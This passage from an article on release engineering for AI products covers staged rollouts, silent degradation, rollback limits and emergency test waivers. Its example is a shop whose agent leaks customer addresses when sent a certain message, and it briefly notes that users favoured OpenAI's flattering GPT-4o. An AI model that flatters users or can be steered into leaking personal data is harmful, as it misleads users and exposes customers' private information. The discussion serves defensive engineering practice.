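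Rollouts also miss rare failures unless traffic is very heavy. A 1% rollout that receives 100 conversations a day would take about 82 years to collect the three million conversations the shop needs to catch a one-in-a-million address leak. A service with a billion requests a day would see about ten such failures on the first day of a 1% rollout. Staged rollout therefore works best for the companies that made it famous and gives a small business much weaker evidence.

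AI products add a further difficulty because they tend to get worse silently, whereas a conventional program often crashes or reports an error when something breaks. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that most monitoring, which tracks response times and error rates, can't trace a change in behaviour to its cause. User ratings can also mislead, as they did when trial users seemed to like OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o.

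A team may also be unable to roll back if the provider of a rented model hasn't kept the old version. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users had no way to select the earlier model. Even when every old component is available, restoring only one can cause a new fault, because the components depend on one another in undocumented ways. An old prompt, for example, may produce a format that the new software can't read. The safe approach is therefore to roll back everything in the manifest together.

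The two methods work well together. The shop can put build D through its four critical tests and then send it to 1% of customers, using the gate to catch harm it couldn't undo and the rollout to catch everything else. If the shop changes the prompt during the rollout, the changed build has to pass the gate before it reaches customers.

### Emergencies and waivers

The gate makes the team wait for testing, which is reasonable when the version in use is sound. In an emergency, that version already fails a critical test, so every hour of testing prolongs the harm.

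Suppose someone discovers on a Saturday that a certain message makes the shop's agent reveal addresses, and strangers start using it to collect about 50 a day. The team adds a filter rule to block the message, creating build E. The refund, identity and emergency scenarios pass by the evening, but the data deletion test can't run until a supplier repairs the test database on Monday.

The first option is to switch off account questions, which ends the leaks quickly but also changes the product. If the shop can't do that, it must choose between waiting two days, which would expose about 100 addresses, and releasing build E, which risks a fault in data deletion. If there is a 10% chance that the filter makes the agent mishandle every deletion request, and five customers a day ask for one, the expected harm over two days is one mishandled request. Releasing is clearly better, and the shop can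 reduce that risk by having staff handle deletions by hand until Monday.

The head of customer service signs a waiver. It differs from simply skipping the test in what it leaves behind:

| | Silent skip | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| What the test record shows | A pass, an old pass or nothing | "Not run", with a link to the waiver |
| Who decided | Nobody, or nobody can tell | The head of customer service |
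| Which build it covers | Unclear | Build E, by its digest |
| What protects customers meanwhile | Nothing | Staff handle deletions by hand |
| When it ends | When somebody happens to notice | Monday at 6 p.m., or with the next build |

A waiver permits the release but leaves the missing test's verdict as "not run", so the test still has to run after the release. If it fails on Monday, the shop has to fix build E or extend the manual handling under a new waiver.

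A waiver should also expire when the reason for it disappears. Fedora makes an exception for last-minute bugs because it can be foolish to delay a release that is otherwise ready. But if another bug delays the release anyway, developers have an extra week to fix the waived one. Cotton, then a Fedora program manager at Red Hat, proposed that a bug should lose its last-minute status whenever the decision at the meeting is "no-go". The current text of the process doesn't include this rule, though it would be a sensible default for any team.

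Repeated waivers are a sign that the list of critical tests is wrong. At the Fedora 42 meeting, nobody had tested installing Fedora alongside macOS, because the project no longer had the hardware. A tester thought the test had outlived its purpose and planned to propose demoting it after the release. Demoting an obsolete test is better than waiving it at every meeting, but if the test still matters, someone has to buy the hardware to run it.
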